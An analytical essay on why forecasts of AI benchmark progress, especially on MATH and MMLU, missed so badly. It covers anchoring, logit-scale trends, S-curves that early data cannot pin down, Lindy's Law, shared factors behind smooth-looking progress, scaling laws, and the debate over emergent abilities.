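Suppose a forecaster had looked up ten benchmarks with very low starting scores and found that two had gained at least 40 points in their first year. She could then have given MATH about a 20% chance of reaching 47% or more. Her median might still have been close to the crowd's, but her 90% interval would probably have included 50.3%.

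Forecasters also had reasons to expect a sudden rise on MATH in particular. Researchers had tested only a few models on it, in only a few ways. The reader who brought up LAMBADA suggested that a model's math scores might jump once it became reliable at basic arithmetic or elementary algebra, because so many problems depend on those skills. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted this was easy to say afterwards.

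Hindsight also affects which examples people choose. The reader brought up LAMBADA after scores on MATH had made a similar jump, and the Dynabench chart shows tests on which AI had already done well. Benchmarks with little progress attract less attention and are easy to leave out. Performance on adversarial CIFAR-10, in Steinhardt's contest, improved less than forecasters expected. A fair estimate would require benchmarks chosen without regard to their results.

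Some forecasters in AI Digest's survey argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, would soon approach the maximum, as scores on past benchmarks usually had once they started climbing steeply. Companies were also working hard to improve their results on it. But the record ended about seven points below the median forecast. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI found that the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so it was puzzled that no single model scored higher.

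The best explanation for why the crowd was nearly certain that MATH scores would stay below 20% is that forecasters neglected this history. That explains less of the MMLU miss, because MMLU was already a year old and the best score on it was far from zero. The crowd's MMLU forecast only needed to be somewhat higher or wider, and a few examples of dramatic first-year gains wouldn't have helped much in deciding how to adjust it.

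### Starting from the current score

People who are asked for a number often start from one in front of them and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Hypermind may have encouraged anchoring by displaying current scores, as one contestant suspected. Anchoring could have affected forecasts for both benchmarks, but it would cause larger errors on MATH. A forecast slightly above 6.9% could be too low by more than 80 points, while MMLU scores had much less room to rise.

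AI Digest's survey provides a partial test of anchoring, because OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while people were still answering. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. Anchoring would produce this shift, but o3's score was also evidence of how fast AI was improving, so forecasters who weren't anchoring should have raised their forecasts too.

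The results on SWE-bench Verified are evidence against a strong anchoring effect. Some respondents reasoned from the outdated record of 55%, yet the median forecast was still too high.

A clearer problem is that some forecasters started from outdated numbers. On an XPT question about the price of computing power, some participants used data so old that they unknowingly forecast future prices above current ones. Superforecasters also did not know about Minerva's result when they made their first MATH forecasts.

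The XPT gave participants four months to revise their forecasts, but revising took effort. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback. By then, the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning and had to rely on notes. Another commenter cites dropout rates of 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts. Many forecasts therefore probably stayed close to their initial values.

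However, forecasters' failure to revise their forecasts can't explain the original misses. Steinhardt's contest closed in September 2021, before Gopher raised the MMLU record, and no new MATH record appeared until the day of the deadline. Failure to revise better explains the low forecasts for MMLU in 2022, when Hypermind's median stayed below the score that two existing models could have achieved together. Prieto's results suggest that the age of forecasts alone wasn't the main problem on Metaculus, where forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

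Starting from the current score does less harm when the range around the forecast is wide. AI Digest let respondents add 80% credible intervals, and between 127 and 149 people gave usable intervals for each benchmark. These contained the outcome 70% of the time on Cybench, 77% on FrontierMath and 86% to 87% on the other three benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue. On benchmarks, these forecasters had roughly the right amount of uncertainty, even where their median forecast was well below the result.

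## How can progress look smooth afterwards and still surprise people beforehand?

A smooth curve can be steep or shallow, so a forecaster who knows that progress will be smooth still doesn't know how high next year's score will be. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecasts for MATH formed a smooth curve, but the record score rose more than twice as fast. MMLU scores climbed without a jump like the one on MATH, but still ended far above the forecasts. Trends can also change pace without warning, and people looking back can pick whichever chart makes the past look most regular.

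Progress can follow a curve with no jumps and still surprise almost everyone, which is the case that matters most here. Some accounts obscure this case by treating smoothness and predictability as the same thing. For example, an online textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes continuous progress as following smooth, predictable trends and calls continuity a measure of "surprise".

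### Continuous paths that nobody can forecast

Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, is the standard mathematical example of a quantity that changes continuously but unpredictably. It moves up or down by chance at every instant. Its path has no gaps, but nobody can predict from its past movements which way it will go next, so the best forecast is its present value. If its change over one year has a standard deviation of σ, its change over *t* years has a standard deviation of σ√*t*, so a forecast four years ahead is twice as uncertain as a forecast one year ahead.

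If the speed of progress follows a random walk (Brownian motion), the score traces a curve without corners, whereas a score that followed the random walk itself would look jagged at any scale. A forecaster who knows today's speed exactly will do well for a while, but the errors build up as the speed drifts. The standard deviation of the forecast error after *t* years is σ*t*^1.5/√3, where σ is the standard deviation of the change in speed over one year. It is eight times as large at four years as at one. Someone who sees no break in the finished curve could wrongly conclude that a four-year forecast would have been easy.

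If progress is continuous, a score will change very little over a short enough period. But a forecaster predicting a score for next June needs to know how short that period is, and continuity alone doesn't determine it.

The average of many possible futures can also be smooth even if none of those futures is. Suppose a new method will raise a score from 10% to 50% at some moment in the next two years, with every date equally likely. The expected score rises in a straight line and reaches 30% after one year, but in every possible future the score jumps directly from 10% to 50% when the method arrives.

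In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky thought AI could advance abruptly, while Christiano expected mostly gradual progress. In the forum discussion, one reader objected that a smooth expected value is very different from smooth actual progress. Christiano was making the stronger claim, that actual progress would be smooth, since he predicted that the performance of AI systems would grow "relatively continuously and predictably". A forecaster who holds only the weaker view should give a distribution with two humps, for example at 10% and 50%, because a single best guess of 30% would mislead everybody.

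### The MATH forecasts as a nearly straight line

Percentages are awkward for judging whether the 2021 forecasts were smooth, because scores can't go above 100% and must eventually level off. Many follow a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. This curve becomes a straight line if each score *p* is converted to its logit, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). That fraction is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and each rise of one logit multiplies it by about 2.7.

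The contest published no logits, but the conversion is simple.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Forecast in logits | Record | Record in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | none | none | 6.9% | −2.60 |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | at least 69.6% | at least 0.83 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | about 98% | about 3.9 |

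The forecasts are close to a straight line when plotted in logits. A line from the first forecast to the last would pass through 22% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, and the crowd forecast 21% and 31%. In percentages the forecasts accelerate, mostly because a straight line in logits becomes an S-curve in percentages, and the lower half of an S-curve gets steeper as it rises.

The crowd expected the record to rise by 2.68 logits by June 2025. It rose by almost that much, 2.61 logits, by June 2022, and by about 6.5 logits, 2.4 times the forecast, by June 2025. The forecast had a sensible shape but far too shallow a slope.

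The shallow slope of the crowd's forecast explains only part of the surprise. Suppose a forecaster in September 2021 had known that the record would reach 98% by June 2025 and had drawn a straight line in logits to that point. Her line would have passed through 21% in June 2022, 29 points below Minerva's result. Measured in logits, the shallow slope accounts for about a third of the crowd's miss that year, and Minerva's jump above the line accounts for the rest. A year later her line would have reached 61%, only nine points below the record. At the later deadlines, the shallow slope mattered more than the jump.

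The logit scale exaggerates small differences near the top. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions could noticeably shift the last entry in the table. But the average pace doesn't depend much on that entry. It is about 1.7 logits a year whether the series ends with 98% or with the 94.8% that settled the Metaculus question at the start of 2025.

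MMLU scores need adjusting because random guessing earns 25%. If each score is measured as a share of the distance from 25% to 100% and then converted to logits, the crowd expected a rise of 0.81 from UnifiedQA's baseline by June 2023. The actual rise was 2.27, or 2.8 times as much. The crowd therefore underestimated the slope on both benchmarks by a broadly similar factor. MMLU is the better example of progress that was fairly smooth and still surprising, because its record rose in several moderate steps, without a jump like Minerva's on MATH.

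### How an error in timing becomes an error in score

Forecasters sometimes predict the right events but get the dates wrong. The size of the resulting error in percentage points depends on how high the score is. Suppose a benchmark follows a logistic curve that rises by one logit a year, and a forecaster predicts the curve's shape correctly but places it a year too late. When she forecasts 5%, the score will be 12.5%, an error of 7.5 points. When she forecasts 38%, it will be 62%, an error of 24 points. When she forecasts 95%, it will be 98%, an error of only 3 points, which few people will notice.

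Somebody who judged the forecaster only by her errors in percentage points would think she had been good, then terrible, then excellent. Comparisons of forecasts for different benchmarks, or for the same benchmark in different years, should take this into account. From June 2022, the MATH record was in the steep middle of the curve, where even a well-informed forecaster should have expected errors of 10 or 20 points.

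It also shows how wide the forecasts should have been. If she is 90% sure that the score will reach 50% within a year of a certain date, her 90% interval for the score on that date has to run from 27% to 73%. The Hypermind crowd's range for MATH in June 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%. At the pace the crowd expected, the record would take about fifteen months to cross that range. The forecasters were in effect claiming to know, almost four years ahead and to within six to nine months either way, when AI would solve half of the problems. Nobody could have known that in 2021, though the contest's software may have pushed the forecasters into giving such a narrow range.

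Jumps produce the reverse pattern, with a small error in time and a large one in score. The crowd's first forecast for MATH got the date exactly right. It predicted a record of 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and the record passed 12.7% that day. But the record also passed 21%, 31% and 50% that day, and the crowd's forecasts for those scores were one, two and nearly three years too late.

### Why early results can't pin down an S-curve

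A forecaster who expects an S-curve still has to find out which one. A logistic curve with ceiling *L*, steepness *k* and midpoint *m* has the formula

S(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))).

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost the same as exponential growth, *L*e^(−*km*) × e^(*kt*). With enough early results, we can estimate *k*, but *L* and *m* appear only in the combination *L*e^(−*km*). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint slightly later can leave that combination unchanged, so the early data can't separate *L* from *m*.

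Both curves in the table have a steepness of one logit a year. One has a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint at year 4, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint about eight months later.

| Year | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| 6 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| 8 | 39.3% | 77.2% |

On a test of 500 questions, luck alone moves a score of 5% by about a percentage point, so nobody could tell these curves apart during the first two years. By year 6 they are 28 points apart.

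Scores on MATH could not exceed 100%, but it was hard to predict how steeply they would rise towards that limit. Forecasters had only one record score to work from, and a curve of any steepness can pass through a single point.

The problem is worse for measures without a known maximum, such as METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines it as the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. (The forecasts discussed earlier used a stricter version that requires 80% success.) GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and the measure has risen roughly exponentially since then.

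*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by a team from the Wharton business school, splits AI progress into two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for reasoning, meaning the ability of newer models to work through a problem at length before answering. By the team's estimate, the first curve passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The paper predicts that the second will pass its own "in the near future" and that capabilities will then level off. The S-shaped version of the model fitted the existing data much better than the two alternatives the team tried.

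Scott Alexander criticised this forecast in a 2026 essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Using a chart that adds the next model released after the team's analysis, he argues that the slowdown hadn't come when they expected it. This weakness was predictable from the algebra because, by the team's own account, growth in reasoning had not yet reached its inflection point. In that part of the curve, very different ceilings look alike, so a close fit to past results couldn't help the team choose among them. The new model shows that this estimate of when growth would slow was premature, but one model doesn't show that the time horizon has no ceiling.

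Alexander gives other examples of forecasters predicting a levelling-off too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that birth rates would stabilise in some countries, even as they continued to fall. Energy forecasters wrongly predicted year after year that solar panel installations would stop accelerating. Alexander also describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to jets and beyond. Each generation levelled off and a faster one replaced it, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Someone who correctly estimated the limit for propeller planes and applied it to all aircraft would have been badly wrong. Similarly, the GPT-2 trend line on MATH was a very bad guide to how high the record score would go, although it showed fairly well what increasing model size alone could do.

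Alexander recommends that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend use Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so after seven years the trend should last about another seven. In the usual mathematical version of the rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. This gives a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that the trend ends within two years, the same figure Alexander gives.

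The rule usefully counters claims that a trend must be about to end, but it is too imprecise to be much of a forecast. The same formula gives a 90% range of four months to 133 years for how much longer the trend will last. The result also depends heavily on the start date chosen. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, it was about twenty months old in May 2026 and had a 55% chance of ending within two years. Alexander acknowledges that understanding the process is better than applying the rule, and he asks people who predict a plateau to produce a model of what will cause it.

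### Trends that change slope

Even a forecaster with plenty of data and the right kind of curve can be wrong if the slope changes. A change of slope doesn't look like a jump. If a measure has been rising by one unit a year and begins to rise by two, it is only half a unit above the old trend after six months, and ordinary scatter between models can hide that gap. After three years the gap is three units.

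Epoch AI's Capabilities Index appears to have changed slope in mid-2024. The index combines results from about 50 benchmarks into a single number for each model, using the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from a large table of scores. The line through the best models became steeper at about the time that reasoning models appeared.

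The apparent acceleration may come from a change in the benchmarks rather than in the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024 onwards, and that most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. The new benchmarks had values of α about 1.5 times as high as the older ones, as would be expected if the index had tilted towards the new models' strengths. One Epoch AI check, on a single benchmark with a lower α, showed no acceleration. Two others did, but they may have the same tilt. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive, which seems right, since reasoning models and tests of reasoning arrived together and their effects are hard to separate.

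A forecaster who had extended the index's trend line from early 2024 would have forecast too low, whichever cause is right. But if the essay is right, her surprise would have come from a change in the tests rather than in AI, and no amount of knowledge about AI could have prevented it.

AI could also change the slope by speeding up its own development, a possibility METR discusses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If a company's progress became twice as fast, a forecaster who projected the earlier pace would expect gains to take a year when they took only six months.

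The growth rate of a total can change even when each of its parts keeps growing at the same rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line looks quite straight, even though revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

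If one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Each company's revenue grows at a constant rate, but a forecaster who extends the growth rate of the total would underestimate it every year. She would do better to forecast the companies separately.

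The reader who objected to Christiano's view suggested that new ideas generally work this way. The first version of a new technology is often only slightly better than what already exists, so it changes the rate of progress without causing a jump. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in large fields people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes. An observer who plots the progress of both can see in advance that the new approach will overtake the old one.

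The MATH results partly support him. Most of Minerva's ingredients had been published by August 2021, so someone could have plotted the second curve then, but nobody had. It wasn't much help as a warning to generalist forecasters, because only someone who already knew what to look for could have found it.

The longer the forecast horizon, the more likely the trend's slope is to change. If there is a 10% chance of a change each year, the chance of at least one is 41% over five years and 65% over ten.

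### Choosing the smooth chart afterwards

People looking back at a technology know how it turned out and can choose which measure, starting date and scale to use in a chart. Some combination nearly always gives a tidy line, and people rarely mention the charts they didn't use. For example, five measures, three starting dates and two scales make 30 possible charts. If each had a 10% chance of looking straight, independently of the others, the chance of at least one straight line would be 96%. Real charts of the same technology overlap a great deal, so the true chance is lower.

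How smooth progress looks depends heavily on the scale used to plot it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On an ordinary scale, the increase was 426 minutes, which makes this one upgrade a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase was 1.3 doublings, a large but fairly normal step compared with the about six doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses this comparison to argue that there is no true scale of AI capability for deciding whether progress is steady or explosive.

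The same dispute arose over computer chess, where people agreed on the data but not on the scale for measuring progress. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) revisits its author's earlier argument that exponential growth in computing power had produced less than exponential progress, because chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a remarkably straight line over several decades. Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement. They had a point, since every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. But a tenfold improvement in the odds of winning isn't obviously a tenfold improvement in chess skill.

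A broad enough measure can grow smoothly even when parts of what it covers change suddenly. Alexander's earlier essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a chart of British economic output over the centuries as one smooth exponential, with a joke that the Industrial Revolution has disappeared. The chart is good evidence that national output grew without a sudden break, but it would have been little use for predicting what machines would do to a particular trade.

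How smooth progress on MATH looks depends on when the chart starts and what it plots scores against. A chart that starts with Minerva in June 2022 shows the record rising from 50% to 70% to about 98%, and nothing looks unusual. A chart that starts a year earlier begins with the largest jump in the benchmark's history, but the jump disappears if scores are plotted against model size instead of time. The regularity in the logit table above also depends on the choice of scale. Logits are conventional for scores with a maximum, but the contestants didn't commit to them in 2021, and the forecasts look less regular in percentages.

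People looking for jumps face the same choices. The forum post *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, examined 38 historical technology trends and found ten large, robust discontinuities. The group measured a jump by how many years of earlier progress it represented, so it first had to decide what the earlier trend was. Some measures, such as chess ratings, tend to rise by a fixed amount each year, and others, such as the size of ships, by a fixed percentage. Assuming the wrong growth pattern can make a jump appear where there was none or hide a real one.

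Grace's group also deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so ten events in 38 trends isn't an estimate of how common jumps are. Some of the jumps mattered less than they sound. One was the Paris Gun, a German weapon from the First World War, which fired shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, six times the previous record for a man-made object, but was mostly a failure as a weapon. A record can jump when an engineer concentrates on one feature, even if what people care about hardly improves.

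### Why many small advances can produce real regularity

There is good reason to expect some trends to be smooth, even before seeing the data. If progress on a measure comes from many small advances that different people make independently, the random variations largely cancel out. If equally useful advances arrive at random, at an average of *N* a year, the typical error in predicting a year's total is 1/√*N* of the average total. That is 100% for an average of one advance a year and 10% for a hundred.

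Christiano makes a similar argument for gradual progress. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it, and somebody usually achieves a slightly worse version before anyone achieves the full one. Big jumps therefore happen mainly where few people are trying. The contrast between MMLU and MATH fits this argument well, since the large laboratories paid far more attention to MMLU.

The reader in the forum discussion objected that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. In 2021 many people worked on language models, but few worked on applying them to competition mathematics. A defender of the theory could therefore have explained either a smooth rise or a jump on MATH by choosing the boundary afterwards. Christiano replied that he thought small, obscure efforts do sometimes pull ahead unexpectedly, but that such cases account for a small share of total technological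 progress however one measures it.

Even if he is right, many small advances make progress predictable only if they are independent, and in AI they often aren't. More spending on computing power helps nearly every project at once, as does a better base model or AI that speeds up research. If a hundred advances arrive in an average year, luck alone gives an error of 10%. If a shared factor also makes all of them more or less valuable by a typical 30%, the combined error is √(0.10² + 0.30²), or about 32%. Almost all of that comes from the shared factor, which averaging over many advances doesn't reduce.

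This may be the most useful single explanation of how progress can look smooth afterwards and still surprise people beforehand. Independent luck would make the curve bumpy, but it cancels out. The shared factor changes the slope of the whole curve without leaving a bump, so nobody sees it on the finished chart. The XPT participants underestimated training costs, a shared factor that changes the slope of many curves at once.

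The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano produced a small test of Christiano's view that progress is gradual. Early in November 2021, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. An earlier DeepMind system, MuZero, had trained on 200 million. If the two had been equally good, that would have been a 2,000-fold improvement in efficiency, and Yudkowsky thought it might flatly refute Christiano's view. Another forum writer made a better comparison, which put the improvement at about fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold improvement in two years was standard for software. DeepMind also published similar results soon afterwards, so the EfficientZero team was not far ahead of DeepMind. Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano.

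He added that even jerky progress looks slow almost all the time, so quiet months on any chart are weak evidence that jumps won't come. Suppose jumps happen about once every two years if Yudkowsky is right, and once every twenty if Christiano is. A year without a jump should then raise the odds in Christiano's favour by a factor of about 1.6, while a month with one should lower them by a factor of ten. Christiano's odds would rise slightly in most months and then lose several years of gains at once, so no short stretch, with or without a jump, could settle the matter.

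### What a fair test would look like

A forecaster who thinks that progress is smooth enough to predict should choose her chart in advance, so that she can't pick a smooth one afterwards. She should name the measure, the scale, the starting date and the type of curve, and publish a range for each future date along with the central line. She should do this for a list of benchmarks drawn up before anyone knows the results, so that the ones where little happened still count. Her ranges have to contain about as many outcomes as she says they will. They should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that the score won't change or that last year's gain will repeat.

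The Wharton team did part of this. They published their curve and a comparison with METR's exponential up to the start of 2029, which let Alexander check the curve against the next model. Their forecast looks poor at the moment, but it was specific enough to test, unlike most claims that AI progress is smooth or about to stall.

The forecaster also has to specify how the measure is calculated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses METR's public data with new statistical models and proposes different time horizons for the same AI systems. METR's own method can also give odd results. According to the essay on y-axes, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon would fall by about a quarter if it had passed every short task it failed. This happens because METR fits one logistic curve to a model's success rate on tasks of all lengths. Removing the failures on short tasks makes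 the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A forecast of next year's time horizon could therefore fail because a model got better at short tasks.

Continuity and predictability should be scored separately. A forecaster could test continuity by setting a limit on how far any single result may raise the record, and predictability by checking how much probability she gave to the actual outcomes. Progress on MMLU after 2021 would have stayed within a limit of 15 points per result, but progress on MATH would not, and the crowd's forecasts failed the predictability test on both. But anyone who proposes 15 points today already knows those results, so the limit would have to be tested on benchmarks that don't exist yet.

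## Can scaling laws predict benchmark scores in advance?

Scaling laws can be used to predict how well a future language model will predict text, sometimes before its training has finished. Benchmark scores are harder to predict. Researchers can predict averages over many tests fairly well, and can often predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, but scores on many individual benchmarks don't follow a simple curve. Forecasters also can't use a law based on computing power to predict when somebody will build a model of a given size, or which new methods its developers will use.

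### From computing power to loss

A scaling law usually predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, the error is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%.

The Chinchilla formula gives the loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. When a laboratory balances the two in the best way, the formula simplifies to one that depends only on computing power:

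L(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*).

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and *E* is the same unavoidable loss as in the Chinchilla formula. The rest of the loss is reducible. Its size depends on *a*, and *b* determines how fast it shrinks as *C* grows. *b* equals αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula. If α and β were both 0.3, *b* would be 0.15. Using ten times as much computation would then cut the reducible loss by 29%, and using a hundred times as much would roughly halve it.

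The formula has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%. They refitted the formula using three interpretations of those counts, and none of the fitted values changed significantly.

However, fitting such a law to small models takes a lot of care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted one to models with 4 to 34 million parameters in *Small-Scale Experiments* and checked it on a model with 268 million. With only four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. An outsider who collects a few published results from small models could easily miss a real regularity.

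The best-known prediction of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, they predicted its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction, though OpenAI shows this in a chart and doesn't state the size of the error.

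### From loss to a score

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how this score is calculated for five families of models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among all possible continuations of the text, then compares it with the probabilities of the wrong options. The model gets the mark only if the correct option has the highest probability.

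At each step, the researchers measured how closely each question's result correlated with computing power. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. Only 40% did after the comparison with the wrong options, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

The MMLU question about Jonathan's exam score shows how this can happen. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 2% to the correct option, the 90th percentile, and 1% to the tempting 95th percentile. A larger model assigns them 6% and 7%. The larger model is three times as likely to produce the right answer, but it scores 0 on the question, while the small model scores 1.

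MATH is not multiple choice, but its scoring rule bends the curve in another way. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the final answer is correct only if every step is right.

| Accuracy on each step | Loss per step | Full answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% |

If a problem takes 20 steps and every step must be correct, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the score from 12% to 82%. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the model had suddenly learned to solve the problems, when it had only become more reliable at steps it could usually do already.

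The example assumes that all problems have the same number of steps and that mistakes are independent. Real benchmarks mix short problems with long ones, and scores on the short ones rise first, which makes the overall curve less steep. This may be one reason MATH scores rose fairly steadily with the size of PaLM and Minerva models.

### From a score to a date

To predict next June's record score, even a forecaster with a perfect law connecting computing power to scores would need to know how much computing power laboratories will use by then. Suppose the score on a benchmark is 30% and rises by one logit for every tenfold increase in computing power. If the largest training runs grow 3.5-fold a year, the score will reach 56% in two years. A forecaster who knows the law but expects growth of only 20% a year, about the rate that XPT participants expected for training costs, will predict 33%.

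Methods also change, and this mattered more on both benchmarks in 2022. According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, while Gopher and Chinchilla each took about 5 × 10²³. At one logit per tenfold increase, the extra computing power would add about five points to GPT-3's MMLU score, but Gopher scored 16 points higher and Chinchilla 24 points higher. Most of the gain on MMLU therefore came from better use of computing power. On MATH, PaLM had reached only 8.8% through size alone.

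### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about sudden gains before the contest's first deadline. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described it as a paradox that a large model's loss was highly predictable but its specific abilities were not. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters correctly added three-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80%.

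Researchers have compared a model's loss, which is its average prediction error, to a seasonal average, and a single ability to one day's weather. Text related to any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so the model can improve quickly at that task while its loss hardly changes.

Part of the jump in addition scores comes from counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right. If answers have four digits and each model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. The last increase is still large, but the middle model no longer looks almost unable to add.

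In June 2022, the month Minerva came out, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They listed MMLU as an example because only the largest models had done much better than guessing.

Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a useful case for forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one example. Its developers suspected a problem with its basic design and suggested training a different kind of model at a similar size. But PaLM, which had the same kind of design, later beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so even experts had misread flat scores as a limit of the approach.

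Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, accepting that a rule giving no credit for partly correct answers could hide gradual improvement. However, they pointed out that scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require every part of a long answer to be right. They measured loss on six tasks with apparent jumps and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were at or near chance. But they couldn't use these measurements to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

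Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case that accuracy and exact-match scores jump while the probabilities the same models give to each token change smoothly and predictably. In later work on multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute some apparent jumps to too few samples. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems.

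Some jumps have causes other than the scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that some discontinuities remain under smooth metrics. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up in two separate groups instead of spreading around an average.

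The choice of metric probably explains much of the jump in arithmetic, and the retrieval task is too artificial to show how often real abilities have hard thresholds. But a forecaster needs to know whether anything she could have measured beforehand would have predicted the score, and she can answer that without settling how many jumps are real.

### Would a better metric have helped a forecaster?

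A smooth metric helps only if a forecaster can choose it in advance, measure it on existing models, and convert it into the score she has to predict. The loss measurements by Wei and colleagues met the first two conditions but not the third. From them, she could have seen that a score stuck at chance might soon rise, which would have been a good reason to widen her forecast, but she couldn't have calculated when it would rise or what it would be.

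Measuring the probability that GPT-3 gave to correct MATH solutions would have helped forecasters a little in 2021. It might have revealed steady progress that the model's score of 5.2% didn't show. But most of Minerva's gain came from further training and voting, so measurements on models without either would not have predicted that gain. On MMLU, GPT-3 already scored well above chance, so hidden progress was a smaller part of the problem.

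OpenAI did find a metric that met all three conditions for part of one benchmark. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. The researchers predicted the average logarithm of the pass rates, using the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*),

where α and *k* are constants fitted to smaller models. Taking the logarithm makes progress visible early. A rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%.

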